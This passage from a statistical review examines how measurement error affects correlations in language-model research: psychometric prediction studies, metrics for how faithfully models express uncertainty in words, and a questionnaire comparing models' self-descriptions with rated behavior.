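For the two questionnaires, this method gives an interval from 0.89 to 1. Moss tested it at reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 and found coverage close to 95% when the data followed a bell curve. Those tests are weak evidence of how it performs at reliabilities near zero, where the formula's approximation becomes inaccurate. Li and Ni tried an interval designed for ratios with uncertain denominators. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, while the full range from −1 to 1 has a width of 2.

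A researcher can use the formula to judge whether sampling error explains an impossible value. Suppose 1,000 answers give an observed correlation of 0.60, and five runs of each instrument give single-run reliabilities of 0.50. The corrected correlation is 1.20, with an interval from about 1.11 to 1.29 if values above 1 are not cut off. Because the whole interval is above 1, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher should look for a broken assumption.

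#### Why clipping hides the problem

Many programs clip the corrected value, reporting 1 when the result is above 1. This makes the reported value possible, but it may be no more accurate. In the simulation with 50 units and a true correlation of 0.4, the usual correction still had more than four times the error of the uncorrected correlation after clipping.

The gated rule gave a possible value in all 100 image classes, but many of these values were probably possible only because the rule clipped them. For example, if a class has an observed correlation of 0.45 and two estimated reliabilities of 0.30, the usual correction gives 1.50. With 500 images and the lenient test, the upper bounds on the reliabilities are only slightly higher than the estimates, so the rule calculates 1.32 and clips it to 1. Researchers should therefore also report the unclipped value.

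In a bootstrap, the researcher should keep draws with a corrected correlation above 1 and clip only the ends of the finished interval, because deleting those draws would lower the interval. Draws with a zero or negative reliability have no meaningful corrected value. If they make up more than 2.5% of all draws, the data can't determine the upper end of a 95% interval for a positive correlation. Similarly, Jerzak and Jessee flag or discard splits of a test whose two halves have a zero or negative correlation.

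The assumptions can fail even when the corrected value is below 1. In the earlier example of shared errors, the true correlation was 0.3, but the correction gave 0.63, which looks plausible.

### Reliability estimates that are too low

If a researcher's estimate of one reliability is half its true value, the corrected correlation will be 41% too high, however large the sample. Cronbach's alpha can cause this error by underestimating reliability. Moss cites a simulation in which alpha was as much as 20% too low, enough to make a corrected correlation about 12% too high.

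The choice of reliabilities can reverse the conclusion of *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026). The study tested whether language models exaggerate the correlations between psychological traits. It used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which contain 16 subscales such as loneliness and agreeableness. Each of 14 models read a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the student's answers to the other six. The researchers correlated the predictions with the students' own scores on the questionnaire the model had read. They then fitted a line to compare these correlations with those among the students' own scores. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the correlations.

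Errors in the students' answers weaken the human correlations, which could produce a slope above 1 even if the models don't exaggerate. The researchers therefore used Cronbach's alpha to correct the human correlations and left the models' correlations uncorrected. If they overcorrected, the slope would be too low.

The lowest alphas, between 0.30 and 0.60, came from a personality questionnaire with only two items per trait. Its developers intended researchers to judge its reliability by retesting people, not by how well the two items agree. Suppose agreeableness has an alpha of 0.30 but a true reliability of 0.60, and correlates at 0.25 with a subscale whose reliability is 0.80. Correcting the correlation with alpha gives 0.51 instead of the 0.36 that the true reliability would give.

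The table shows the corrected slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Scores included | Pairs of scores | Range of slopes | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
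| One total score per questionnaire | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

The models appear to understate the correlations in the first row and exaggerate them in the last two. Hsu and colleagues trust the last two because the alphas are better in those rows, and conclude that the models exaggerate the correlations even after the correction.

Poor alphas explain only part of the difference between the rows. The four worst two-item subscales appear to be gone by the second row, and the nine that remain all have respectable alphas, but the average slope is still below 1, at 0.92. It rises to 1.30 only after four more subscales are removed, and the rise may reflect which traits remain among the last ten pairs. The total scores have another weakness, since they combine different traits, such as positive and negative emotions, into one number. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the models exaggerate.

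#### Can a model's answers have a reliability?

The paper doesn't correct for measurement error in the models' results, on the grounds that a language model has "no measurement-error reliability analogue at the subject level". Rerunning a model does add no measurement error here, because the researchers always took its most probable answer, which doesn't change between runs. But the wording of the prompt can also change the results. In the paper's checks on one model and 50 students, the uncorrected slope ranged from 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the prompt and on how the researchers converted the model's probabilities into an answer.

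Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did compute a reliability coefficient for models in a similar study, *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave models the personality scores of 816 people and had the models predict those people's answers to nine other questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.87 for the models' answers and 0.75 for the people's, and was higher for the models on 16 of 18 scales.

If 0.87 were also the right reliability for the models in Hsu and colleagues' study, correcting for it would raise the slopes in the last row from 1.19–1.39 to about 1.28–1.49, so leaving out this correction makes the models appear to exaggerate less. Only one of the two scores in each of the models' correlations is a prediction. The other is the student's own score, and the model read the same answers, so any error in those answers can affect both scores.

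The omission matters more for Liu and colleagues' conclusion. They also corrected only for noise in the human answers, found slopes close to 1, and concluded that models recover the correlations that people's answers would show without noise. For correlations between two sets of predictions, each with a reliability of 0.87, correcting the predictions too would raise a slope of 1 to 1.15.

However, alpha may overstate the reliability of a model's answers, because one mistaken impression of a person can affect every item, just as it can when a rater fills in a checklist. Repeating the predictions with several wordings of the prompt would give a better estimate of reliability.

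## Is the weak link between how sure models sound and how sure they are a measurement artefact?

Several studies since 2024 have found that a language model's wording is a poor guide to its certainty. They measure wording and certainty in much the same way as the study of 1,000 answers, with an automated rater and repeated sampling. Noise in these measurements probably hides part of the link between the two. But it can't explain the plainest finding, that models hardly ever hedge unless prompted to.

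### How the studies measure faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the design. They split an answer into assertions and score each one twice on a scale from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how probable a reader would think the assertion is, going only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict it. The score for the whole answer is

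faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In an example from *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini was asked to name the producer of the film *Yuva* and wrongly answered "A.R. Rahman". The decisiveness was 1 and the confidence was 0.40, so the faithfulness was 0.40.

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers would favor models that are nearly always certain, because they could score well by always sounding sure. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten results to get conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). If a model always sounds completely sure, its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the scale. They treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to certainty.

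Five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged when they were certain and answered without hedging when they were uncertain.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem with political statements from a fact-checking website. They trained a version of GPT-4o to rate assertiveness, using 800 texts that people had rated. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings but only weakly with the model's internal certainty. People's own ratings correlated with internal certainty a little better, as we would expect if the automated rater were noisy, but the correlation was still weak.

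Liu and colleagues extended the cMFG design to 16 models, ten datasets and five prompts. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when they were not asked to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of the five prompts for each dataset. They also tried "metacognitive" prompts, which tell the model that it has a precise sense of its own uncertainty. With the most effective of these, which also listed hedges with matching probabilities, scores on the PopQA dataset reached 0.75.

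### High scores without any link

A cMFG of 0.5 is the right baseline only for a model that always sounds completely sure. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness, c, whatever the model's certainty. The average gap over confidence levels from 0 to 1 is then (c² + (1 − c)²) ÷ 2, which gives these scores:

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
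| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that hedged every answer by the same moderate amount could therefore score 0.75, even though its wording would carry no information about its certainty. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is correct only if every answer is either fully decisive or not decisive at all. If the levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is 0.67.

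The cMFG can also be low when decisiveness and confidence are perfectly correlated. If decisiveness rises linearly from 0.8 to 1 as confidence rises from 0 to 1, the correlation is 1 but the cMFG is only 0.60.

This makes the gains from better prompts hard to interpret. The 0.75 that GPT-4o-mini reached with metacognitive prompts is no higher than a model could get by hedging everything equally. We can't tell from the score whether the prompts led models to hedge when they were unsure or just to hedge more overall.

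Empty bins cause another problem. At a confidence of 0.5, the gap can't exceed 0.5, so a model with answers in every bin can't score much below 0.25, however misleading its wording is. Liu and colleagues report several scores below 0.20 and a few of 0.00, so some bins must have been empty in those cases, and the scores depend partly on how the program handled them.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a version called cMFG*, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and averages only over the range of confidence that the model shows. But the baseline then moves even further from 0.5. If confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.90.

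### What noise does to the score

Random error affects a faithfulness score differently from a correlation. Suppose a model is perfectly faithful, so that its true decisiveness always equals its true confidence. The measured scores will still differ, and taking the absolute value stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If the error in the difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gap is s × √(2 ÷ π), so

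expected faithfulness = about 1 − 0.8s

Gani and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.019 for their rater on short hedged answers, so it typically missed the human rating by 0.14. Estimating confidence from twenty samples per answer adds a typical error of 0.09 if true confidence is spread evenly. Together these errors give s = 0.16, so a perfectly faithful model would score about 0.87. The noise would have to be three times as large to lower the score to 0.60. Its variance would then be 0.25, while the variance of true confidence is 0.083.

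Noise affects the score of an already unfaithful model much less. If the true gap is 0.40 on every answer, the same noise lowers the score only from 0.600 to 0.599, because it shrinks about as many gaps as it widens. If a model always sounds completely sure, unbiased noise in the confidence estimates leaves the cMFG at 0.5.

Sorting answers by measured confidence adds another distortion. Answers land in the low bins partly because their samples happened to disagree, so their true confidence is higher on average than the measured value, an effect called regression to the mean. In the earlier case where true agreement rates bunch near 0.9, answers with 10 matches in 20 samples have a measured rate of 0.5 but a true rate of 0.63 on average. Even if the wording reflects the true rate exactly, the model will seem overconfident in this bin.

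The low bins contain few answers, but cMFG gives them the same weight as the crowded ones. For a perfectly faithful model in this case, with no error in the decisiveness scores, the simple average of faithfulness is 0.95, while the average over the six bins that 1,000 questions would normally fill is 0.91. Regression to the mean can therefore make a faithful model look somewhat overconfident, but it can't produce scores near 0.5.

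### How well the raters agree with people

Liu and colleagues checked their rater on 300 short answers that they had rewritten to include a hedge. They compared its scores with survey ratings of how probable each hedge sounds to people. The correlation was 0.665 for their own setup and 0.210 for Yona and colleagues' scoring setup. Gani and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a correlation of 0.884. Both studies also compared their raters' scores with people's ratings of the longer texts in Ghafouri and colleagues' collection.

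If the human ratings were error-free and the rater's errors were independent, each of these correlations would be the rater's noise ceiling, and its square would be the rater's reliability. The last column shows the correlation we would observe if the true correlation were 0.8 and the confidence estimates contained no error.

| Scoring setup | Texts | Correlation with people (ceiling) | Implied reliability | True correlation of 0.8 appears as |
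|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Short | 0.210 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Liu and colleagues | Short | 0.665 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Gani and colleagues | Short | 0.884 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues | Long | 0.680 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gani and colleagues | Long | 0.629 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On these figures, the 2024 setup would have hidden almost any link. But the 0.210 may not apply to the 2024 ratings, because it may come from the old prompt with a different model. The 2024 study used Gemini Ultra, which isn't among the seven candidate raters that Liu and colleagues list. In that study's own check of 100 hedged answers, the ratings generally agreed with the same survey.

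The other ceilings are doubtful too. The rater's prompt contains several of the survey's results, including scores of 0.129 for a sentence with "little chance" and 0.224 for one with "we doubt", so the test partly measures whether the rater can repeat numbers from its prompt. Liu and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best of many combinations of model and prompt, which tends to overstate the winner's performance.

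On the other hand, the survey is an imperfect standard. It gives one average per phrase, so correctly rating "probably" as firmer in one sentence than in another counts as an error. People also disagree about the longer texts. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, a typical coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of all the coders, so a rater that reaches 0.68 does about as well as a typical coder.

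The biggest difficulty is range restriction. The short test used hedges from across the scale, whereas ordinary answers contain few hedges, so none of the figures in the table can safely correct a correlation across ordinary answers.

#### Correlations between averages

Liu and colleagues report correlations between decisiveness and confidence for 16 models. Most are weak, ranging from −0.22 to 0.65 with a median of about 0.13. Each model's correlation is based on about 50 points, and each point is an average over roughly 1,000 answers to one dataset under one prompt.

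Averaging removes nearly all the random error, so attenuation can't be why these correlations are low. A likelier reason is that they pool five prompts meant to change a model's wording without changing its certainty, which adds variation in decisiveness unrelated to certainty. Decisiveness could follow certainty closely under each prompt and still correlate weakly with it across all 50 points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.13 also has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.39. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's firmer answers are the ones it is surer of.

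### How the studies sampled their answers

The reliability formula for agreement rates assumes independent random samples. Yona and colleagues met this assumption by comparing one fixed answer with 20 resampled ones. For the three spreads of true rates tabulated earlier, the reliability would be between 0.67 and 0.95, so sampling error would shrink a correlation by at most 18%. They also report that confidence scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on their own labels for 100 examples. That shows the judge could recognise contradictions, but not how much the scores would change with 20 new samples.

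Liu and colleagues report using beam search, which looks for the 20 most probable sequences of tokens instead of drawing answers at random. Running it again gives the same 20 sequences, so there is no sampling error and the formula doesn't apply. But the share of sequences that agree is not the model's probability of agreeing, because each sequence counts equally. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% can count as much as the right answer with a probability of 60%.

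In the published examples, many of the 20 answers from GPT-4o-mini are identical. That can happen with random sampling but not with beam search, which keeps only different sequences. The procedure may therefore have differed between models, and the confidence scores may not mean the same thing for each.

One of those examples shows a fault that more samples would not fix. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o-mini replied that the author was uncertain. Nearly all its other answers said the same, so the method gave the model a confidence of 1.0, treating its consistent admission that it didn't know as certainty. Its decisiveness was 0.35, so its faithfulness was also 0.35, lower than the 0.40 for the unhedged wrong answer about *Yuva*.

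In both studies, a single model scored decisiveness and also judged whether the samples agreed. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the models they tested. If the judge scored "possibly Kumaar" as too tentative and also failed to count it as matching "Kumaar", decisiveness and confidence would both be too low. The gap between them would then shrink, and the tested model would look more faithful than it is. Such shared errors can't explain low faithfulness scores. Errors in opposite directions could, but nobody has shown that they occur. Gani and colleagues used separate models for the two tasks and still found a weak link between decisiveness and resampled confidence.

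### Three estimates of confidence in one text

Gani and colleagues measured confidence in three ways on the same reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. DeepConf uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. RCC (recurrent confidence chain) combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states and carries confidence forward from step to step. The sampling method restarts the model before a given step, draws ten continuations, and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

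The first two columns of the table describe one trace about a legal question, with a decisiveness of 0.565. The last two give the average cMFG* of two models over five datasets.

| Confidence estimate | Confidence in one trace | Faithfulness of that trace | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Sampling | 0.880 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

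The choice of estimate even changes which model looks more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B is ahead on DeepConf and RCC, and QwQ-32B on sampling.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. DeepConf has no natural maximum, so the study divides its values by 8 and caps them at 1. On one set of science questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B had an average decisiveness of 0.74 and an average confidence of 0.84. Dividing by 9 instead would have lowered the average confidence to about 0.75 and nearly closed the gap, but it would hardly have changed a correlation between the two measures.

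Across whole traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. The rater's noise can't explain this difference, because both comparisons use the same decisiveness scores. If the two estimates were noisy measures of one underlying certainty, the ratio of the correlations would equal the ratio of the square roots of the estimates' reliabilities. The reliability of the sampling estimate would then be at most (0.10 ÷ 0.63)², or about 0.03.

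A reliability of 0.03 is implausibly low. With ten continuations at each of 20 steps, sampling error in the average for a trace has a standard deviation of at most about 0.035, so the true averages would have to differ between traces by less than 0.01 to give such a low reliability. The two estimates almost certainly measure different things.

The stronger correlation isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because DeepConf is computed from the same words that the rater reads. A step that begins "Wait, maybe" may sound hesitant and also leave many plausible next words, whereas an equation sounds firm and has predictable next words. Decisiveness and DeepConf could then correlate because both respond to style. The spread of plausible next words may instead be the uncertainty that the hesitant phrase expresses, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

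In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Under that definition, resampling is the right standard for a final answer, and a close match with token probabilities could not replace it. They think current models express their uncertainty poorly but see no obstacle in principle to doing it well, since the task depends only on the model's own state and not on knowing what is true.

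### Taking the rater out

If a noisy decisiveness rater were hiding a strong link, a study that doesn't use such a rater should find it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) averaged a model's resampled confidence over the sentences in which it used a particular hedge, such as "it is likely", for 13 models on 11 datasets. A language model still had to find the hedges, but that is easier than rating decisiveness, and on 300 hand-checked samples it found all of them with few false alarms.

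This design also allows for models that use hedging words differently from people. If a model uses "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure, the human-based rater would give it a lower confidence rating, but here "perhaps" would have a high and stable average confidence.

Liu and Cohan measured the spread of these averages with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient was only 0.08 to 0.29 across the hedges that a model used on one dataset, which they interpret as poor separation. That result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nine hedges from "about even" up to "almost certain" have a coefficient of just under 0.2 in the survey of human perceptions. A speaker who used only those nine hedges, and meant what people understand by them, would fall within the models' range.

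For 12 of the 13 models, confidence varied more between datasets for the same hedge than between hedges on the same dataset. A reader who learned how confident a model was when it used "likely" in trivia answers could not assume the same confidence when it used the word in mathematics.

Random error is unlikely to explain the weak link. The averages included only hedges used at least ten times, and raising the minimum to 100 hardly changed the variation between datasets in the five models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.36, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it stayed at 0.33. If individual confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of only 0.03.

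Liu and Cohan found that most models' hedges ranked similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or more when having no hedge counted as an option. Without that option, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for every model. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is a fairly dependable sign of lower certainty, but the choice of hedge is a much less dependable one.

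With a metacognitive prompt, the confidence behind different hedges became more alike in all four models tested, and the coefficient for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Prompts of this kind had produced the highest cMFG scores in the 2025 study. Both results make sense if the prompts mainly make models hedge more, without better matching their hedges to their certainty.

### How much noise could explain

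The result for ordinary prompts is not an artefact of noise. If a model never hedges, readers can't tell from its wording which answers it is unsure of, and anyone can confirm the absence of hedging by reading the answers. The correlation between decisiveness and certainty is then undefined or depends on tiny differences in the rater's scores, so there is no meaningful correlation to correct for measurement error.

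Random error also can't move an average over many answers by much. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version further trained on long reasoning traces. On the science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while DeepConf rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The further-trained version sounded far more hesitant but was no less certain by that measure. The rater might still be making a systematic error by taking "let me check that" as doubt when it is only a habit of reasoning models.

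Noise matters more for the faithfulness of single reasoning steps, because each confidence score comes from only ten continuations and the rater's mean squared error on longer texts was 0.038. Even a perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.81 under the sampling method. The two models scored about 0.67. If the measured gaps between decisiveness and sampled confidence follow a bell curve centered on zero, removing the noise would raise that to roughly 0.73. A center near zero is a reasonable assumption, since decisiveness exceeded sampled confidence in 45% of cases and fell short of it in 46%. Noise would then account for less than half of the total shortfall from 1 to 0.67.

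For models that do hedge when asked, measurement error could weaken the correlation substantially. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.30 across one model's answers to a hedging prompt, and the sampling estimate has a reliability of 0.91. The corrected correlation would be 0.36 if the rater's reliability were 0.78, as the newest short-answer test implies, and 0.47 if it were 0.44. The 0.04 implied for the oldest setup would give a correlation of 1.5, which is impossible, so that figure is a poor estimate of the rater's reliability.

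These studies don't supply all the data needed to correct the correlation confidently for measurement error. Liu and colleagues and Gani and colleagues report how well their raters agree with people, but not an ICC for repeated ratings of the same ordinary answers. The nearest substitute is Gani and colleagues' comparison of scoring texts one at a time and in batches of 20, which gave similar results. A correction would also require confidence estimates from two separate sets of random samples, and a correlation across answers from one model under one prompt.

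## What happened when other studies accounted for noise?

Correcting for noise has changed some results much more than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of their behavior, and most of the correlations stayed near zero after correction. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores for the same prompts, and correction raised the correlations by roughly half. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared LLM judges with workers whose average ratings were so noisy that little can be concluded from a correction.

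The table gives examples from each. It also includes the image study by Li and Ni, because one of its two measures is an uncertainty estimate.

| Study | Units | Instruments | Observed | Reliabilities | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras, guardedness | 25 models | Questionnaire; human ratings | −0.14 | 0.98; 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Contreras, verbosity | 25 models | Questionnaire; human ratings | 0.40 | 0.99; 0.31 | 0.71 |
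| Spangher and colleagues, code review | Versions of a prompt | Recovery by a second model; match with human comments | 0.33 | 0.83; 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Li and Ni | 50,000 images | Early training error; dynamic uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.73 on average, as implied by the correction | 0.88 |
| Lyu and Thompson | 307 occupations | LLM judge; workers' ratings | 0.25 | Not estimated; 0.09 | 0.83, but very uncertain |

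### Models' descriptions of themselves

Earlier studies had found that a model's answers to personality questionnaires don't predict its behavior, but those questionnaires were written for people. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The final questionnaire uses 100 of them to measure five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness, and verbosity, which here includes unrequested disclaimers and offers of more help.

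The models also responded to 20 everyday requests, five times each. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Every correlation uses each model's average rating, so it is based on only 25 points.

Rerunning the questionnaire gave almost the same scores, with reliabilities from 0.97 to 0.99. The human averages were much noisier, even though a typical model's average combined 37 ratings. To estimate their reliability, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column of the table shows the published interval with both ends divided by the same square root as the correlation.

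| Trait | Observed correlation | Reliability of human averages | Corrected correlation | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.67 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | −0.99 to 0.42 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | −0.63 to 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 1.26 |

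Contreras concludes that noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the near-zero results for the first four traits. The evidence is strongest for guardedness, which people rated most reliably. Its corrected correlation is slightly negative, and the upper end of the interval is only 0.21. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

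For responsiveness and boldness, the corrected correlations are small, but both intervals extend to 0.67, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The average correlation over all five traits is more precise, at 0.09 before correction with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Dividing that upper limit by the average noise ceiling of 0.65 gives about 0.28, so the questionnaire can't be a good guide to behavior on all five traits.

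#### How far to trust the verbosity result

The corrected correlation for verbosity is 0.71, but its interval runs from below zero to above 1. (The rounded figures in the table give 0.72, or 0.74 with Cronbach's alpha in place of the rerun reliability.) The interval would be wider if it allowed for error in the reliability of 0.31. If we treat each model's 37 ratings as independent replicates, that reliability has a standard error of about 0.20. The corrected correlation would be 0.56 if the reliability were one standard error higher, and 1.21 if it were one standard error lower.

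Contreras found better evidence for the link in a separate analysis, which calculated a correlation across models for each of the 20 requests. For verbosity, 13 of the 20 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.22 (p = 0.008). This suggests the link would also appear with new requests. It is weaker evidence about new models, because all 20 correlations came from the same 25 models. A study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 across models.

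Response length provides another check because words can be counted without error. Models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the average length of their responses. Human ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.44 and the judges' ratings at 0.87, which Contreras treats as evidence that LLM judges rely too heavily on length. But noise in the human ratings could explain most of that difference. Correcting for their reliability of 0.31, by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, raises the human correlation to 0.79.

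The corrected values for verbosity are also slightly inconsistent. If people's true ratings correlated at 0.79 with length and at 0.71 with self-description, then length and self-description would have to correlate at 0.13 or more, but the observed correlation is 0.12. With 25 models, this gap could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that 0.31 is too low, which would make 0.71 an overcorrection.

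#### Errors that the reliabilities miss

The questionnaire's reliability of 0.97 to 0.99 applies to rerunning the same items. Contreras also tested 60 items in which the model chooses a response to a described situation. On matching topics, scores from these items correlated with scores from the ordinary items at an average of −0.07. If the claim is about models' self-descriptions in general, item format is also a source of error, and reliability across the two formats is about zero. In that case, at least with these items, there is no stable self-description whose correlations could be corrected. The corrected values in the table apply to only one questionnaire format.

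An earlier version of the analysis contained a scoring mistake that reliability could not reveal. Some items describe the opposite of a trait, so agreeing with them should lower the score. The analysis reversed those items when computing reliability but not when comparing the scores with behavior. For guardedness, the mistaken scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. The earlier version had reported a positive correlation between self-described and observed guardedness, which disappeared once the mistake was fixed.

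When Contreras used only the four requests meant to bring out responsiveness, the correlation between responsiveness and self-description was −0.42, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.12. This looks significant, but the averaged human ratings had a reliability of −0.01, so they contained only noise and could correlate with self-description only by chance or through a shared error. The correlation needs to be tested with better ratings before anyone tries to explain it, and Contreras treats it only as a hypothesis for later studies.

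#### Why LLM judges agreed with the questionnaire

Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), though it would not be after correcting for having tested five traits.

Some of this difference should appear even if people and judges perceive the same quality, because the human averages are noisier. Suppose the judges' averages contain almost no noise and the true correlation is 0.53 for both. Noise would then reduce the human correlation to 0.53 × √0.47, or 0.36. The observed 0.18 is lower, but its interval extends to 0.46. The significance test compared the two observed correlations, which would differ in this case because of noise alone, so it can't show that people and judges perceive responsiveness differently.

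Contreras also ran a test that allows for this noise. If a single quality accounts for the links among self-description, human ratings and judge ratings, then

correlation of self-description with people ≥ correlation of self-description with judges × correlation of people with judges

Noise in the human ratings shrinks both sides by the same factor, so it can't make the inequality fail. People and judges correlated at 0.59, which makes the right-hand side about 0.32. The observed left-hand side, 0.18, is too low to satisfy the inequality, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07 and includes zero. This is therefore only weak evidence that self-description and judge ratings share something that human ratings don't.

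The correlation between models' self-descriptions and judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after adjusting for response length, exclamation marks and the amount of formatting, such as headings and bullet points. So if the two do share something, it isn't a simple response to format. Judges also can't have favored their own provider's models, because no judge rated one. Contreras suggests that training gives many models a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model could describe itself in those terms, and a judge could give higher ratings to responses that match them, even where people notice no difference.

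The shared part is probably limited. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the correlation between people and judges from 0.59 to 0.86, which leaves about a quarter of the variance in the judges' ratings unexplained by what people perceive. But a researcher who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have found a respectable correlation of 0.53, and correcting it for noise would have made it look even better.

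### Passing a rule from one model to another

Spangher and colleagues studied how well language models can put a concept into words. They correlated two measures of a prompt that asks a model to judge texts by some criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

The first measure tests whether another model can recover the rule behind the prompt. One model uses the prompt to label a set of texts yes or no. A second model gets the labeled texts but not the prompt, and writes a rule to reproduce the labels. The first model then applies that rule to new texts. The recovery score is the mutual information between these labels and the ones the original prompt produces for the same texts. It is 0 bits if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and 1 bit if they match perfectly and half are yes.

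The second measure is an AUROC that compares the labels from the original prompt with labels based on human comments, such as whether a peer reviewer mentioned the criterion. If the two measures rise and fall together, a researcher can use recovery to choose a good prompt without human labels.

For each criterion, the researchers compared roughly 10 to 30 versions of the prompt. They calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across these versions, then averaged the correlations over the criteria in each field. The two measures used different texts, so an unusual set of texts could not raise or lower both.

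#### Half the data or all of it

To estimate reliability, Spangher and colleagues split the data behind each measure in half and correlated the halves. The study's scores use all the data, so these correlations need the Spearman–Brown conversion to estimate full-data reliability. An earlier version of the results applied the conversion to only three of the six fields. The current version reports results with and without it for all six.

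| Field | Observed | Corrected with half-data reliabilities | Corrected with full-data reliabilities | 95% interval for the full-data version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Creative writing | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| Code review | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Humor | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
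| Press releases | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.88 |

Code review was the only field for which the researchers predicted a range, 0.37 to 0.51, before running the analysis. With the full-data reliabilities, the corrected value is 0.48, which is inside that range. The researchers report 0.62, which is above it, because they used the half-data reliabilities, which overcorrect. The discrepancy was probably due only to a missing step in the arithmetic, although the reliability of the recovery score for this field came from an earlier run and may not fit these data exactly.

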